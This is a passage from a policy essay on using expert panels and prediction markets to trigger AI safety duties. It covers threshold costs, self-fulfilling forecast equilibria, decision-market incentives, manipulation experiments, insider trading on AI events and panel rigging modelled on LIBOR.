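The total includes the cost of the duty and the damage from attacks, and assumes that the duty stops 40% of the attacks it precedes. Never imposing the duty would cost $2,350 billion, and always imposing it would cost $3,410 billion. As the formula predicts, 10% is the cheapest of the three thresholds. Even at that threshold, four out of five alarms are false, and the rule misses more than half of the attacks.

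Weather researchers turn such counts into a score called relative economic value. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting heavy rain, uses a scale on which a perfect forecast scores 1 and the best policy without any forecast scores 0. In the example, perfect foresight would save $846 billion. The 10% threshold saves $200 billion, which scores 0.24, while thresholds of 5% and 20% score 0.17 and 0.14. So a legislator who sets the threshold at half or double the right level loses 30% to 40% of the benefit, but still does better than one with no trigger.

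But people may not tolerate so many false alarms. In the British pilot, flooding followed only nine of 36 advisories in the areas studied, according to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues. Emergency responders said they could do little more than raise awareness if fewer than 70% of warnings proved right. With the 10% threshold, only 20% would prove right, and the companies paying for the false alarms would certainly point this out.

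### Starting and stopping the duty

A single reading above 10% could be a mistake, so the example rule requires the forecast to stay there for 30 days. When the median first passes 10%, panel members see each other's forecasts and reasons, then forecast again after 15 and 30 days. The duty starts only if the median is above 10% each time. Discussion can help, since Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of epidemic risk converged notably after people saw the laboratory trial's results and each other's answers.

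Suppose the panel has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake in any quarter, which means at least one mistaken crossing in 34% of years. Requiring a second answer to agree would cut that to 4% if the errors in the two answers were independent. The real drop would be smaller because the same people would be answering. At a true risk of 15% a year, waiting 30 days for the second answer costs about $250 million in expected damage and saves about $160 million in compliance. The rule could skip the wait when the median is above 20%.

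The duty ends when the median has been below 7% for 90 days. The gap between the two levels prevents the duty from repeatedly restarting when the median hovers around 10%. While the duty is in force, the panel forecasts what the risk would be if the duty were lifted, as in Abaluck's proposal. Under the example rule, the duty also expires after 12 months unless a new forecast above 7% renews it, so it can't continue just because the panel has stopped meeting. The law itself expires after five years, which forces legislators to look at its record.

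Forecasts may also stay too low, so the rule needs a backstop trigger based on observed events. Such a trigger can come too late if used alone, as American bank regulation shows. Since 1991 regulators have had to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but capital often falls only after other problems have appeared. *Bank Regulation* (2011), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that more than 300 banks had failed since 2007, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that failed after going through this process between 2008 and the report caused the fund a loss. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year, yet in many cases regulators did nothing or acted only in the final days before failure. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would force them to act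 earlier.

The example rule's duty therefore also starts, whatever the panel forecasts, if an AI-enabled attack cuts off essential services to 10,000 people for two hours, or if a model carries out such an attack on its own in a realistic test. In the table above, the forecast misses 57% of attacks. If these two triggers caught half of those, the rule would miss about 29%, but it would also produce more false alarms.

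Koessler and colleagues would start safeguards mainly when a model is observed to reach a chosen capability, as in an if-then commitment. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine a decision and would use them mainly to choose that capability. Companies then don't have to follow a number that changes every quarter, but the approach only works if someone has thought of the right capability. Developers already do something similar: according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk and don't state how likely or severe the harm would be.

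### How automatic the duty should be

Legislators also have to decide how much choice the agency has once the forecast passes the threshold.

| Legal effect | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The duty starts at once | Speed, and no chance for anyone to stall | A bad forecast binds everyone |
| The duty starts unless the agency rebuts the forecast | A way to stop obvious mistakes | Companies will press for rebuttals |
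| The agency must decide within a deadline | Judgment about evidence the forecast left out | Time, and the agency may choose to do nothing |
| The agency must publish reasons for acting or not | A public record at little cost | Any protection, if the agency explains itself and does nothing |

Aid agencies prefer an automatic response. A manual for Red Cross Red Crescent societies says that ideally nobody has decisions left to make once a forecast passes the trigger. People who have a choice often don't act. In the British rainfall pilot, 86% of responders found the alerts useful, but only 59% took any action after an advisory. Central banks, by contrast, treated their thresholds as prompts rather than automatic triggers, which protected them when their unemployment forecasts were wrong.

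A deadline for regulators to act helps only if the threshold that triggers it is crossed early enough. American regulators have 90 days to deal with a bank whose capital is critically low, but *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that failed banks caused higher average losses under this system than before it.

The value of a rebuttable presumption depends on how well the agency distinguishes false alarms from correct ones. If it rebuts half of the 80 false alarms in the table and only a tenth of the correct ones, the total cost falls from $2,150 billion to $2,106 billion. If it gives in to pressure and rebuts half of all alarms, whether or not they are correct, the cost rises to $2,250 billion and the trigger loses half its benefit.

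For the example rule, reporting should start at once when the median passes 2%, because starting it by mistake does little harm. At 10%, the agency should have the 30-day waiting period to rebut the forecast by publishing its reasons and evidence that the panel didn't have. If a separate law covered a pause, the forecast should only require the agency to decide by a deadline whether to impose one. Koessler and colleagues suggest similar intermediate steps, such as notifying a regulator who can veto the activity, or requiring extra tests.

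### Running the rule without legal force

The rule should first run for about two years with no legal effect. An evaluation of a UN drought-aid trigger in Ethiopia, *Evaluation Report of OCHA's Anticipatory Action Trigger* (2021), recommended automating the trigger gradually, having the people affected help set the thresholds, and planning a way to stop. The AI Futures Project wants pilots of its AI proposals, and Winter and Bullock (2026) argue more generally in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they impose heavy rules.

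During the trial, the panel would answer every quarter, and the regulator would announce when the duty would have started or ended and publish the decision it would have made. Developers would estimate what compliance would have cost, to improve the figure for C. Two separate teams should also apply the rule to the same evidence to test whether they reach the same result. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree.

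A large attack probably won't happen during the two-year trial, so the trial would mostly test the procedure and the forecasts of smaller events. The law should state beforehand what would count as success, such as the panel predicting smaller attacks better than a forecast that assumes last year's rate will continue.

A back-test can start immediately, because many AI forecasts already have outcomes. It could use eight events that forecasters gave probabilities for and that then happened: the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the three increases in OpenAI's risk ratings, and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. A 10% threshold would have caught four of the eight with the superforecasters' numbers for the tournament questions, and six with the experts' numbers. A 5% threshold would have caught six and seven, respectively. The Millennium Prize forecast was exactly 5%,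 so whether it counted would depend on whether the law set the threshold at "above 5%" or "at least 5%".

This small test can't measure false alarms, because every event on the list happened. A proper test would use every question the forecasters answered, including those that resolved No, with the forecasts as they stood at the time. The designers should choose the threshold and waiting period using older questions, then test them on newer ones, because it is easy to find a rule that fits questions whose answers are already known. They should also test triggers based on observed results, such as the virology test that AI passed years earlier than most forecasters expected.

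## When the rule changes the forecast it relies on

A forecast trigger starts a duty that is meant to lower the same risk the forecasters are estimating. If the question doesn't specify what they should assume about the duty, their estimate depends on whether they expect it to start, and whether it starts depends on their estimate.

Suppose an attack has a 12% chance of happening within a year without the duty and a 5% chance with it, and the duty starts if the forecast is 10% or more. If forecasters expect the duty to start, they should answer 5%, but that forecast keeps the duty from starting, so the chance is actually 12%. If they expect it not to start, they should answer 12%, which triggers the duty and lowers the chance to 5%.

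Let q be the probability that the duty starts. In percentage points, the overall risk f is

f = 12 × (1 − q) + 5 × q = 12 − 7q

If f is above 10, q must be 1, which makes f equal to 5, a contradiction. If f is below 10, q must be 0, which makes f equal to 12, also a contradiction. That leaves only f = 10, which requires 7q = 2, so q is 2/7, or about 29%. For this forecast to be right, the regulator would have to impose the duty at random, with that probability, whenever the forecast was exactly 10%. The law in this example always imposes the duty at 10%, so no forecast is consistent with the law.

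A panel that assumed current policy would continue would alternate between 12% and 5%, the start-and-stop cycle that Abaluck's "given resumption" condition prevents.

The more a duty reduces the risk, the wider the range in which no forecast is consistent. The example rule's restrictions apply at a forecast of 10% and remove 40% of the risk, so no forecast is consistent when the risk without them is between 10% and about 16.7%. Above that range, the forecast stays over 10% even with the restrictions in force. The reporting duty starts at 2% and removes only a fiftieth of the risk, so it has this problem only between 2% and 2.04%.

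### No consistent forecast, or several

In a rational expectations equilibrium, forecasts turn out to be right on average, given what people do in response to them. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that there is typically no such equilibrium if a central bank strictly targets private forecasts of inflation. If the bank always succeeded, those forecasts would always equal the target, and the bank could no longer infer from them which interest rate had achieved this.

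Looser rules based on private forecasts are prone to the opposite problem, in which several different forecasts would each prove right. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but needs its own explicit model of the economy to set policy.

If an AI duty increased the danger, more than one forecast could be correct given the same evidence about AI. Suppose the duty starts when the forecast risk reaches 10%, and its restrictions would raise the actual risk from 8% to 11% by driving customers to less careful foreign developers. A forecast of 8% would be correct because the duty wouldn't start, but a forecast of 11% would also be correct because it would trigger the duty.

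### One price, two levels of danger

With a market, the regulator also has to work out what the price means. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyzed this for a regulator who watches a bank's share price. Suppose the regulator wants to help any bank whose shares would otherwise be worth less than $5, and help adds $2. A price of $6 could mean that the bank is healthy and nobody expects the regulator to help, or that its shares would be worth $4 without help and everyone expects the regulator to provide it.

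In the model, traders collectively know the bank's true condition. The regulator sees the price and has its own rough estimate of that condition, which is never off by more than a fixed amount. The regulator can tell the two banks apart if that amount is less than half of what the help adds, or less than $1 here. Its estimate would then always be below $5 for the $4 bank and above $5 for the $6 bank.

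When the limit is slightly less than half, there are also equilibria in which the regulator helps banks that don't need help. If the regulator's estimate is too poor, there is no equilibrium, which Bond and colleagues interpret as dealers refusing to trade.

The same reasoning applies to a contract that pays $1 if an AI-enabled attack happens. Suppose the duty removes 40% of the risk. At a price of 7.2 cents, the risk without the duty could be 7.2%, if traders expect no duty, or 12%, if they expect one. The two possible risks are closest at 6% and 10%, so the regulator would need its own estimate to be accurate to within two percentage points to tell them apart. Nobody has shown such accuracy for an unprecedented attack, and a regulator who had it would need the market much less.

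An automatic rule doesn't solve this. Bond and colleagues proved that a regulator who commits in advance to follow the price of one security will make the wrong decision over a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of the action. In the bank example, that range is at least $2 wide.

That model assumes the price already reflects everything traders know. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) instead studies cautious traders who each have part of the information. When a government uses its own evidence to help weak firms, the help partly protects traders who have overestimated a firm. Traders therefore trade more on what they know, and the price becomes more informative. Help that depends only on the price gives them no such protection, because they can already see the price.

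A government that takes moderate corrective action should therefore commit to relying on the price less than it will later want to. The opposite holds for actions that make a weak firm's position worse, such as closing it. Most AI duties are meant to be corrective, so this is an argument against basing them on a market price alone.

A duty that is always in force might also help. In *Trading for Bailouts*, Ahnert, Machado and Pereira (2020) found that promising banks a minimum level of support in advance can make the market more informative, because less then depends on the later decision. An AI law could require basic reporting at all times and use forecasts only to decide whether stricter duties apply.

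### Bank debt that turns into shares

The closest real proposal to a market trigger is contingent capital, bank debt that converts into shares when the bank gets into trouble. Some economists wanted a low share price to trigger the conversion because accounting figures often reveal trouble too late, as they did under the American bank rules described earlier.

Sundaresan and Wang (2015), in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger*, argued that when a bank's bonds convert to shares below a set share price, the shares have no single equilibrium price unless investors expect conversion to transfer no value between shareholders and bondholders. Suppose conversion happens below $5 and costs shareholders $2 a share. A share worth $5.50 without conversion could trade at $5.50 if traders expect no conversion. If they expect one, it could trade at $3.50, which would trigger the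 conversion they expected.

However, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error in the proof. When trading is continuous and the bank's value moves randomly, a conversion that hurts shareholders can have a single equilibrium price. Simpler models without that continuous random movement can still have several equilibria, and a panel that answers once a quarter probably resembles those models more. The correction also concerns conversions that push the price further past the trigger, whereas an effective AI duty pushes the forecast back across the threshold.

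In *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013) tested both kinds of conversion with 424 students in 34 sessions. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade shares worth between $2 and $8. The shares were worth 60 cents less to four of the traders, which gave the two groups a reason to trade. Conversion was the right decision if the higher of the two values was below $5. Conversion added $2 to the value of a share in some rounds and subtracted $2 in others.

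In one version, conversion was automatic if the median price was below $5. In another, students acting as regulators saw only the median price and earned money for deciding correctly. The share of wrong decisions near the threshold was:

| Who decided | Conversion adds $2, value $4.40–4.99 | Conversion adds $2, value $5.00–5.59 | Conversion subtracts $2, value $5.00–5.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | 58% | 8% | 67% |
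| Regulator | 34% | 50% | 45% |

Most of the automatic trigger's mistakes were within 60 cents of the threshold, a much narrower range than the theory allowed. The regulators' mistakes were more spread out. This favors the automatic trigger, because mistakes close to a well-chosen threshold cost little. Under the example rule, failing to start the duty at a risk of 11% gives up $2.2 billion of expected protection but saves $2 billion in costs, for a net loss of $0.2 billion.

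A third version added a market in tickets that paid $1 if the regulator chose conversion. Bond and colleagues had proved that such a market should solve the problem completely, because it reveals how much of the share price comes from the expected action. The ticket market made prices more accurate, and it reduced mistakes in most ranges when conversion added value. But when a share was worth $5.00 to $5.59 and conversion would add $2, the tickets sold for 52 cents on average, which gave the regulators almost no information, and they were wrong about as often as before.

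In a follow-up experiment by Davis and Prescott (2017), regulators made fewer mistakes than an automatic trigger when conversion lowered the value of shares, particularly if they had their own evidence. When conversion raised the value, the trigger did better, even against regulators with their own evidence. An effective AI duty is closer to the second case, so the experiments give less support than the theory does for relying on a regulator's private information. However, the traders were students who traded for under two minutes and knew roughly what the shares were worth. Nobody trading on AI attacks would know the true risk, so prices would probably be less accurate.

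### When the exchange refunds the bets

The example rule avoids the contradiction described at the start of this section by asking for the risk if no new duty starts. The answer is then 12% whether or not the regulator acts. But in a market, the exchange would have to refund all bets on that question once the duty started, which would discourage traders from giving the warnings that a trigger relies on.

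Suppose the no-duty contract trades at 7 cents and a trader has good evidence that the risk is 15%. If the trader buys until the price reaches 10 cents, the duty starts, the exchange returns everyone's money, and the trader earns nothing. Stopping at 9.9 cents instead leaves the trader with contracts worth 15 cents each on average. The price could therefore stay just below the threshold even if every informed trader thought the risk was far above it.

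The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that decision markets have this kind of flaw. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates it with a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to be profitable according to the market. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third.

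If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, the solar forecast never counts, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays the expert for having improved the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasts are always the best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Payments must also be larger when an unlikely option is chosen. If the regulator withheld the duty 2% of the time after a forecast above the threshold, the no-duty bets would count in those cases and pay 50 times the normal amount. Traders would then have the same expected reward for a correct warning as for a correct reassurance.

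At a risk of 15%, the example rule's duty is worth $1 billion more than it costs, so withholding it 2% of the time would cost $20 million on average. That may be a fair price for honest forecasts. But if an attack followed, the government would have to explain that it had withheld protection because of a lottery. The sponsor's worst loss would also rise 50-fold, from $351,000 in the earlier market example to about $17.6 million. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would shift this risk to someone else. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows that such a market can use ordinary tradable contracts and still give traders the same expected payoffs.

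In practice, traders may exploit the flaw less than they could. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) describes online experiments in which participants knew how many black balls two urns contained and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn. A computer then drew from the urn with the higher price, and bets on the other urn didn't count.

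When people traded alone, the worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and nobody could gain by misleading it. With a second trader present, there was no sign of misleading trades. When the computer chose at random, with better odds for the higher-priced urn, it chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time, and lone traders were no more honest in their pricing. That rule was much more random than a 2% lottery, so the result doesn't rule out a small lottery. Participants earned only about $2.50 each, and people might work harder to find a profitable lie if millions of dollars were at stake.

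Chen and colleagues also describe a method without lotteries, in which the regulator asks a single expert what to do and pays according to the result. Suppose the expert's fee falls by $50,000 if an attack happens and by $2,000 if the duty starts, the same ratio as the damage and cost in the example rule. An expert who thinks the duty removes 40% of the risk will then recommend it exactly when the risk without it is above 10%. The regulator gets an honest recommendation but no probability to publish, and the whole decision depends on one person.

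### What changes with a panel

The original contradiction also arises with a panel, even if its members earn nothing for accuracy. Asking the panel what the risk would be without the duty resolves it, as long as the wording rules out the misleading kind of conditional forecast described earlier.

Panel members who receive a fixed fee lose nothing if their forecast triggers the duty and can't be scored. If they earn prizes only in years without the duty, they have the same reason as traders to keep their forecasts below the threshold, although one member can rarely move the median. Under the example rule, panel members should therefore receive a fixed fee for the main forecast. They can still earn prizes for forecasting smaller attacks, if they submit those forecasts after the regulator has announced whether the duty applies.

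A panel can also end up with the market's problem if its members copy market prices. Suppose the risk without the duty is 12%, but a market on attacks trades at 7.2 cents because traders expect the duty. A panel member or AI forecaster who reads 7.2% as the risk without the duty will make the panel's forecast too low. AI forecasters that rely heavily on market prices are especially likely to make this mistake.

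A second market on whether the duty will start would help to correct it. If the attack contract trades at price P and the market gives the duty a probability Q of starting, the risk without the duty is roughly

P / (1 − 0.4 × Q)

With P at 7.2%, the risk without the duty is 7.2% if Q is zero, 9% if Q is one half and 12% if Q is 1. But the result depends heavily on the duty's effect. If the duty removes 60% of the risk instead of 40%, the 12% becomes 18%. As in the experiment, Q would be least informative when the risk was close to the threshold. A panel doesn't need this calculation because its members can give separate forecasts with and without the duty.

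The regulator's private evidence, such as audit results and unpublished incident reports, is useful whether the forecast comes from a market or a panel, but the two models differ on the effect of publishing it before trading. In the model by Bond and colleagues, publishing removes the equilibria in which the regulator acts too often. In the model by Bond and Goldstein, publishing reduces traders' advantage, so they trade less and the price becomes less informative. This conflict doesn't arise with a panel paid a fixed fee, and the regulator can show its members the evidence in confidence.

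A panel paid a fixed fee doesn't need a lottery to be honest either, but a lottery would let the regulator check some forecasts of what would happen without the duty, which nobody could otherwise score. A milder lottery would start the duty a few weeks earlier for some randomly chosen developers. That would add some evidence about how much the duty reduces smaller incidents, without leaving the whole country unprotected.

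Even a carefully worded rule can still affect the forecast, because developers who see it rise to 9% may improve their safeguards to avoid the duty. That is a good result, but it can make the law appear to do nothing. If the risk would be 12% without the law and the threat of the duty keeps it at 9%, the duty never takes effect. When the example rule comes up for renewal after five years, legislators should therefore also ask the panel how high the risk would be without the law.

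## Manipulation of markets, panels and evidence

The restrictions in the example rule would cost about $2 billion a year, so developers would have a strong reason to want the forecast just below 10%. If the rule relied on a market, one of them might be able to buy that result cheaply. Suppose the market uses the automated market maker described earlier, with b at $1 million, and the price of a contract on the attack is 12%, which is also the true risk. A manipulator can push the price down to 8% by buying about 450,000 contracts that pay $1 each if no attack happens. They cost about $405,500. The manipulator gains about $44,500 if there is no attack and loses the whole stake if there is one, so the expected loss is

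0.12 × $405,500 − 0.88 × $44,500 ≈ $9,500

A developer that bore only a tenth of the duty's cost would save $200 million, more than 20,000 times as much.

Other traders can make manipulation more expensive. Anyone who knows that the risk is 12% can buy the opposite contracts at 8 cents, and the manipulator's expected loss becomes their expected gain. Suppose they restore the price within an hour, and the rule uses the average price over 30 days instead of a single closing price. The manipulator must then hold the price at 8% for slightly more than half of the 720 hours. That takes about 360 purchases, with an expected loss of $3.4 million and an actual loss of $146 million if the attack happens. Pushing the price down every hour, but only to 9.9%, would halve the expected loss.

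Even $3.4 million is less than 0.2% of the duty's cost. A larger b raises the cost of manipulation in proportion, but it also raises the sponsor's possible loss. The calculation also depends on other traders noticing within an hour and being confident enough to bet against the manipulator.

The example rule uses a panel's median, which nobody can move directly by trading. But panel members and AI forecasters read market prices, so a manipulated price could still influence the forecast.

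### Experiments on manipulated markets

Early laboratory experiments suggested that manipulators would fail. In 2006 Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Each half of the traders could rule out a different wrong amount, so together they had the answer. In some sessions, certain traders earned extra money if the median price was high. The other traders knew which way these manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate than without them.

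Hanson and Oprea later published a model in which a manipulator can improve accuracy. Traders correct for the push they expect. The part they can't predict leaves the manipulator trading at a bad price, which makes it more profitable for others to find out the true value. In the example above, each correction from 8% back to 12% is worth about $9,500 on average to a trader who knows the true risk. Thirty corrections would be worth about $286,000, enough to pay for some research. The model assumes that traders have enough money and can find out the true value if they pay for research.

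Porter then helped design a much harder test. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, ran markets with eight traders, each of whom had a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Separate forecasters watched the trading and invested according to what they thought the answer was. In most periods of one session, the market also included a manipulator who knew the answer and had a third of all the cash. Manipulators were paid only according to how much the forecasters invested in the wrong answer, and earned nothing from trading.

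Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues combined was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price carried practically no information. Offers that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, which suggests that a regulator should look at more than the last price. But there was only one session of each kind, with 20 three-minute periods.

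The largest test used real markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi chose 817 questions on Manifold, a site where people trade with a play currency that they could at the time convert into charity donations. They randomly moved each market's price up or down by five percentage points or left it alone. This opened a gap of about 10 points between the raised and lowered markets, which would have disappeared if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

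| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| At once | About 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

If a market on the attack in the example rule behaved like this, a price pushed from 12% to 7% would recover only to about 8.6% after 30 days and 9.2% after 60. Averaging the price over a month would hardly help, because it would be too low for the whole month.

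Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of manipulation can last because traders learn from the price. Someone who sees a contract fall from 50% to 45% may suspect that other traders know something they don't, and lower their own estimate. In the simulations, the more weight traders gave to the price, the less of the manipulation they reversed. When traders simply adopted the price as their own belief, it never recovered.

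When the same question was also on Metaculus, which gave traders another forecast to consult, they undid 47% of the push within a week, compared with 23% for other questions, although this difference was only marginally significant. Traders undid 33% in markets with an above-average number of participants and 17% in the rest. A follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results, at an average cost of $15.72 a market.

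These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. A heavily traded market would probably recover better, but a market on a rare AI attack is likely to be thinly traded, for the reasons given earlier.

A wealthy trader can also keep prices in a large market almost fixed for a while. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examines every trade on Intrade's market for the 2012 US presidential election, in which people bet more than $230 million. One trader made over a third of all bets on Mitt Romney to win. On Election Day, this trader's standing offers to buy Romney contracts and sell Obama contracts were so large that Intrade's prices hardly moved for hours, while prices on a rival exchange, Betfair, moved sharply. The offers disappeared just as voting ended in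 Colorado, and Intrade's prices immediately jumped to match Betfair's.

The trader lost $6.9 million. Nobody knows the motive, but Rothschild and Sethi think the trader was probably trying to make Romney's chances look better to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They judge the attempt modestly successful, even though the market's forecasts were accurate overall.

### Why the results differ

In the 2006 experiment, the manipulators paid for their own trading losses and had no more money than the other traders. Everyone knew they wanted a higher price. There were also several of them, so each could leave the expensive trades to the others. Deck and colleagues removed all these obstacles to manipulation. On Manifold, the manipulators spent little, but few people were watching, and those who were could not tell a random bet from an informed one. Intrade's manipulator had plenty of money,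 but so did some traders on the other side, and everyone could see what was happening from Betfair's prices.

The studies also measured different things. Intrade's prices could be accurate over two years and still be misleading for an afternoon. A forecast trigger may depend on that afternoon's prices, particularly if the law uses the price at a set time.

A developer facing an expensive duty is more like the manipulators in Deck and colleagues' experiment than those of 2006, because it has a lot of money and small trading losses don't matter to it. In the regulator's favor, traders would know that developers want a low price. They might be less sure about other manipulators. Campaigners for a pause and investors who had bet against AI companies' shares might push the price up.

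### When officials stop trusting a good price

Manipulation can also do harm without moving the price. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. The world was in one of three states, and the traders together had enough information to work out which. The managers saw the prices and voted for a policy. Each manager earned 400 units from the right policy, lost 400 from a wrong one, and earned 100 from a safe option, whatever the state. In some periods, two traders would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a particular wrong policy.

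Without manipulators, the highest price pointed to the true state in over 90% of markets. With manipulators, that fell to 75% when everyone knew they were present and 68% when people knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present. Even at 68% accuracy, following the highest price would have earned an average of 144 units, compared with 100 for the safe option.

The managers often didn't follow it. When there were no manipulators but the managers suspected there might be, they gave up 37% of what the right policy could have earned them. When manipulators were present, the managers did worse than if they had ignored the market, partly because they sometimes voted against what the prices indicated.

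A developer that can't change a forecast may be able to spread rumors that someone else has manipulated it, and an agency that wants to avoid a fight will be glad of an excuse to reject it. This is a reason to limit the agency's power to reject forecasts that trigger regulation.

### Insiders at AI companies

Many questions about AI depend on decisions by a few people. In October 2026, traders on Polymarket put a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The following month, Anthropic delayed training its next model over safety concerns, as Ars Technica reported in an article listed on AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Anyone in the company who knew about such a plan could have profited by betting on it, and those in charge could have bet first and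 then chosen the date.

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the risk posed by traders who have confidential information from the risk posed by traders who can influence the event. AI company staff can pose both.

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets (quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*). The report also cites the data company Unusual Whales, which analyzed Polymarket's public ledger and flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome.

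In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that in late 2025 the engineer used Google's internal data to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket on Google's announcement of search results, and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Other users had already begun to voice suspicions about the account publicly, and prosecutors say the engineer tried to hide the trades with a service that makes cryptocurrency payments more private (Insurance Journal, *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket*, 2026).

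Outside evaluators would need watching too. In September 2026, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). A person who tests unreleased AI models has much the same opportunity to bet with inside knowledge.

Exchanges have started to act against insider trading. Kalshi noticed that one user had traded about $4,000 with "near-perfect" success on questions about videos by the YouTube star MrBeast, and the user turned out to be one of MrBeast's video editors. The editor lost his job (Pollard, 2026), and Kalshi fined him $20,000 (Roberts, 2026).

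The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American prediction markets, also sued the Google engineer. According to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026), the agency adopted a rule in November that requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, with a new reporting system starting on January 29, 2027. The identity data should make it easier to see whether 13 new accounts belong to one person.

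Suspicious betting patterns are weak evidence of insider trading on their own. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) examined 78,496 bets on unlikely outcomes on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. But someone who makes thousands of such bets will sometimes win big. After The New York Times questioned a trader's winning bets on Senate races, *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory* (Abrams, 2026) found that the trader's wider history suggested other explanations.

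The law also leaves gaps. As Levin and colleagues explain, the CFTC's main antifraud rule doesn't ban all trading on inside information. It generally applies when someone deceptively obtains or uses confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on an employer's secrets may break the rule. A developer that bets on its own secrets breaches no such duty, so it might break the rule only if it deceived others, for instance with a false statement. Some exchanges have stricter rules.

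Insiders have the information that a trigger needs, but outsiders trade less when they expect to lose to them, and other people can read the signal too. Suspected insider bets on military events attracted copycats and could have warned foreign adversaries (Gillison, 2026, *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*). Criminals could likewise infer from a sudden rise in the price of a contract on an AI attack that a new model is worth trying.

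The worst case is an insider who can cause the event. With b at $1 million and a price of 3%, an attacker could buy contracts until the price reached 50%. The contracts would cost about $663,000 and pay about $3.5 million after the attack. Buying that many would also raise the alarm, but subsidizing such a bet is a poor idea for a government.

A better way for a regulator to get insiders' information is to offer a confidential channel and a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Under a similar scheme for AI, an employee could profit from a warning without betting on a disaster.

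### Panels with something to gain

A panel is harder to manipulate from outside, but its members can be lobbied, offered jobs or chosen for their opinions. Suppose 11 members give an attack these probabilities:

3%, 5%, 7%, 8%, 9%, **11%**, 12%, 14%, 18%, 25%, 40%

Even a panel's median forecast is vulnerable to manipulation when it is close to the threshold for restrictions. For example, a median of 11% might be just high enough for the restrictions to apply. If a member who said 14% is persuaded to say 2%, the median could fall to 9% and the restrictions would no longer apply. A minister who can replace a single member can change the result in the same way.

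Members may also care about the policy. Someone who thinks AI companies need restrictions anyway has a reason to answer 15% whatever the evidence, and loses no money by doing so, because the example rule pays members a fixed fee for the main forecast. But the median gives them no reason to exaggerate beyond 15%, because an answer of 90% has the same effect as one of 15% if the result would otherwise be below 15%. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that under a median rule, people do best by stating the result they want, which may differ from the probability they believe.

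LIBOR shows what can happen when a lot of money depends on a panel's estimates. This interest rate determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day, a panel of large banks estimated what they would pay to borrow. The administrator dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest, much as Chile drops the highest and lowest copper forecasts.

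Trimming did not prevent rigging. Suppose 16 banks submit 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%. After the administrator drops the four highest and four lowest answers, the average is 5.075%. If the bank that would have said 5.11% says 4.90% instead, the administrator drops that answer, but 5.03% replaces 5.11% among the answers that count. The average falls to 5.065%. On a $10 billion contract, that difference of a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000 over three months.

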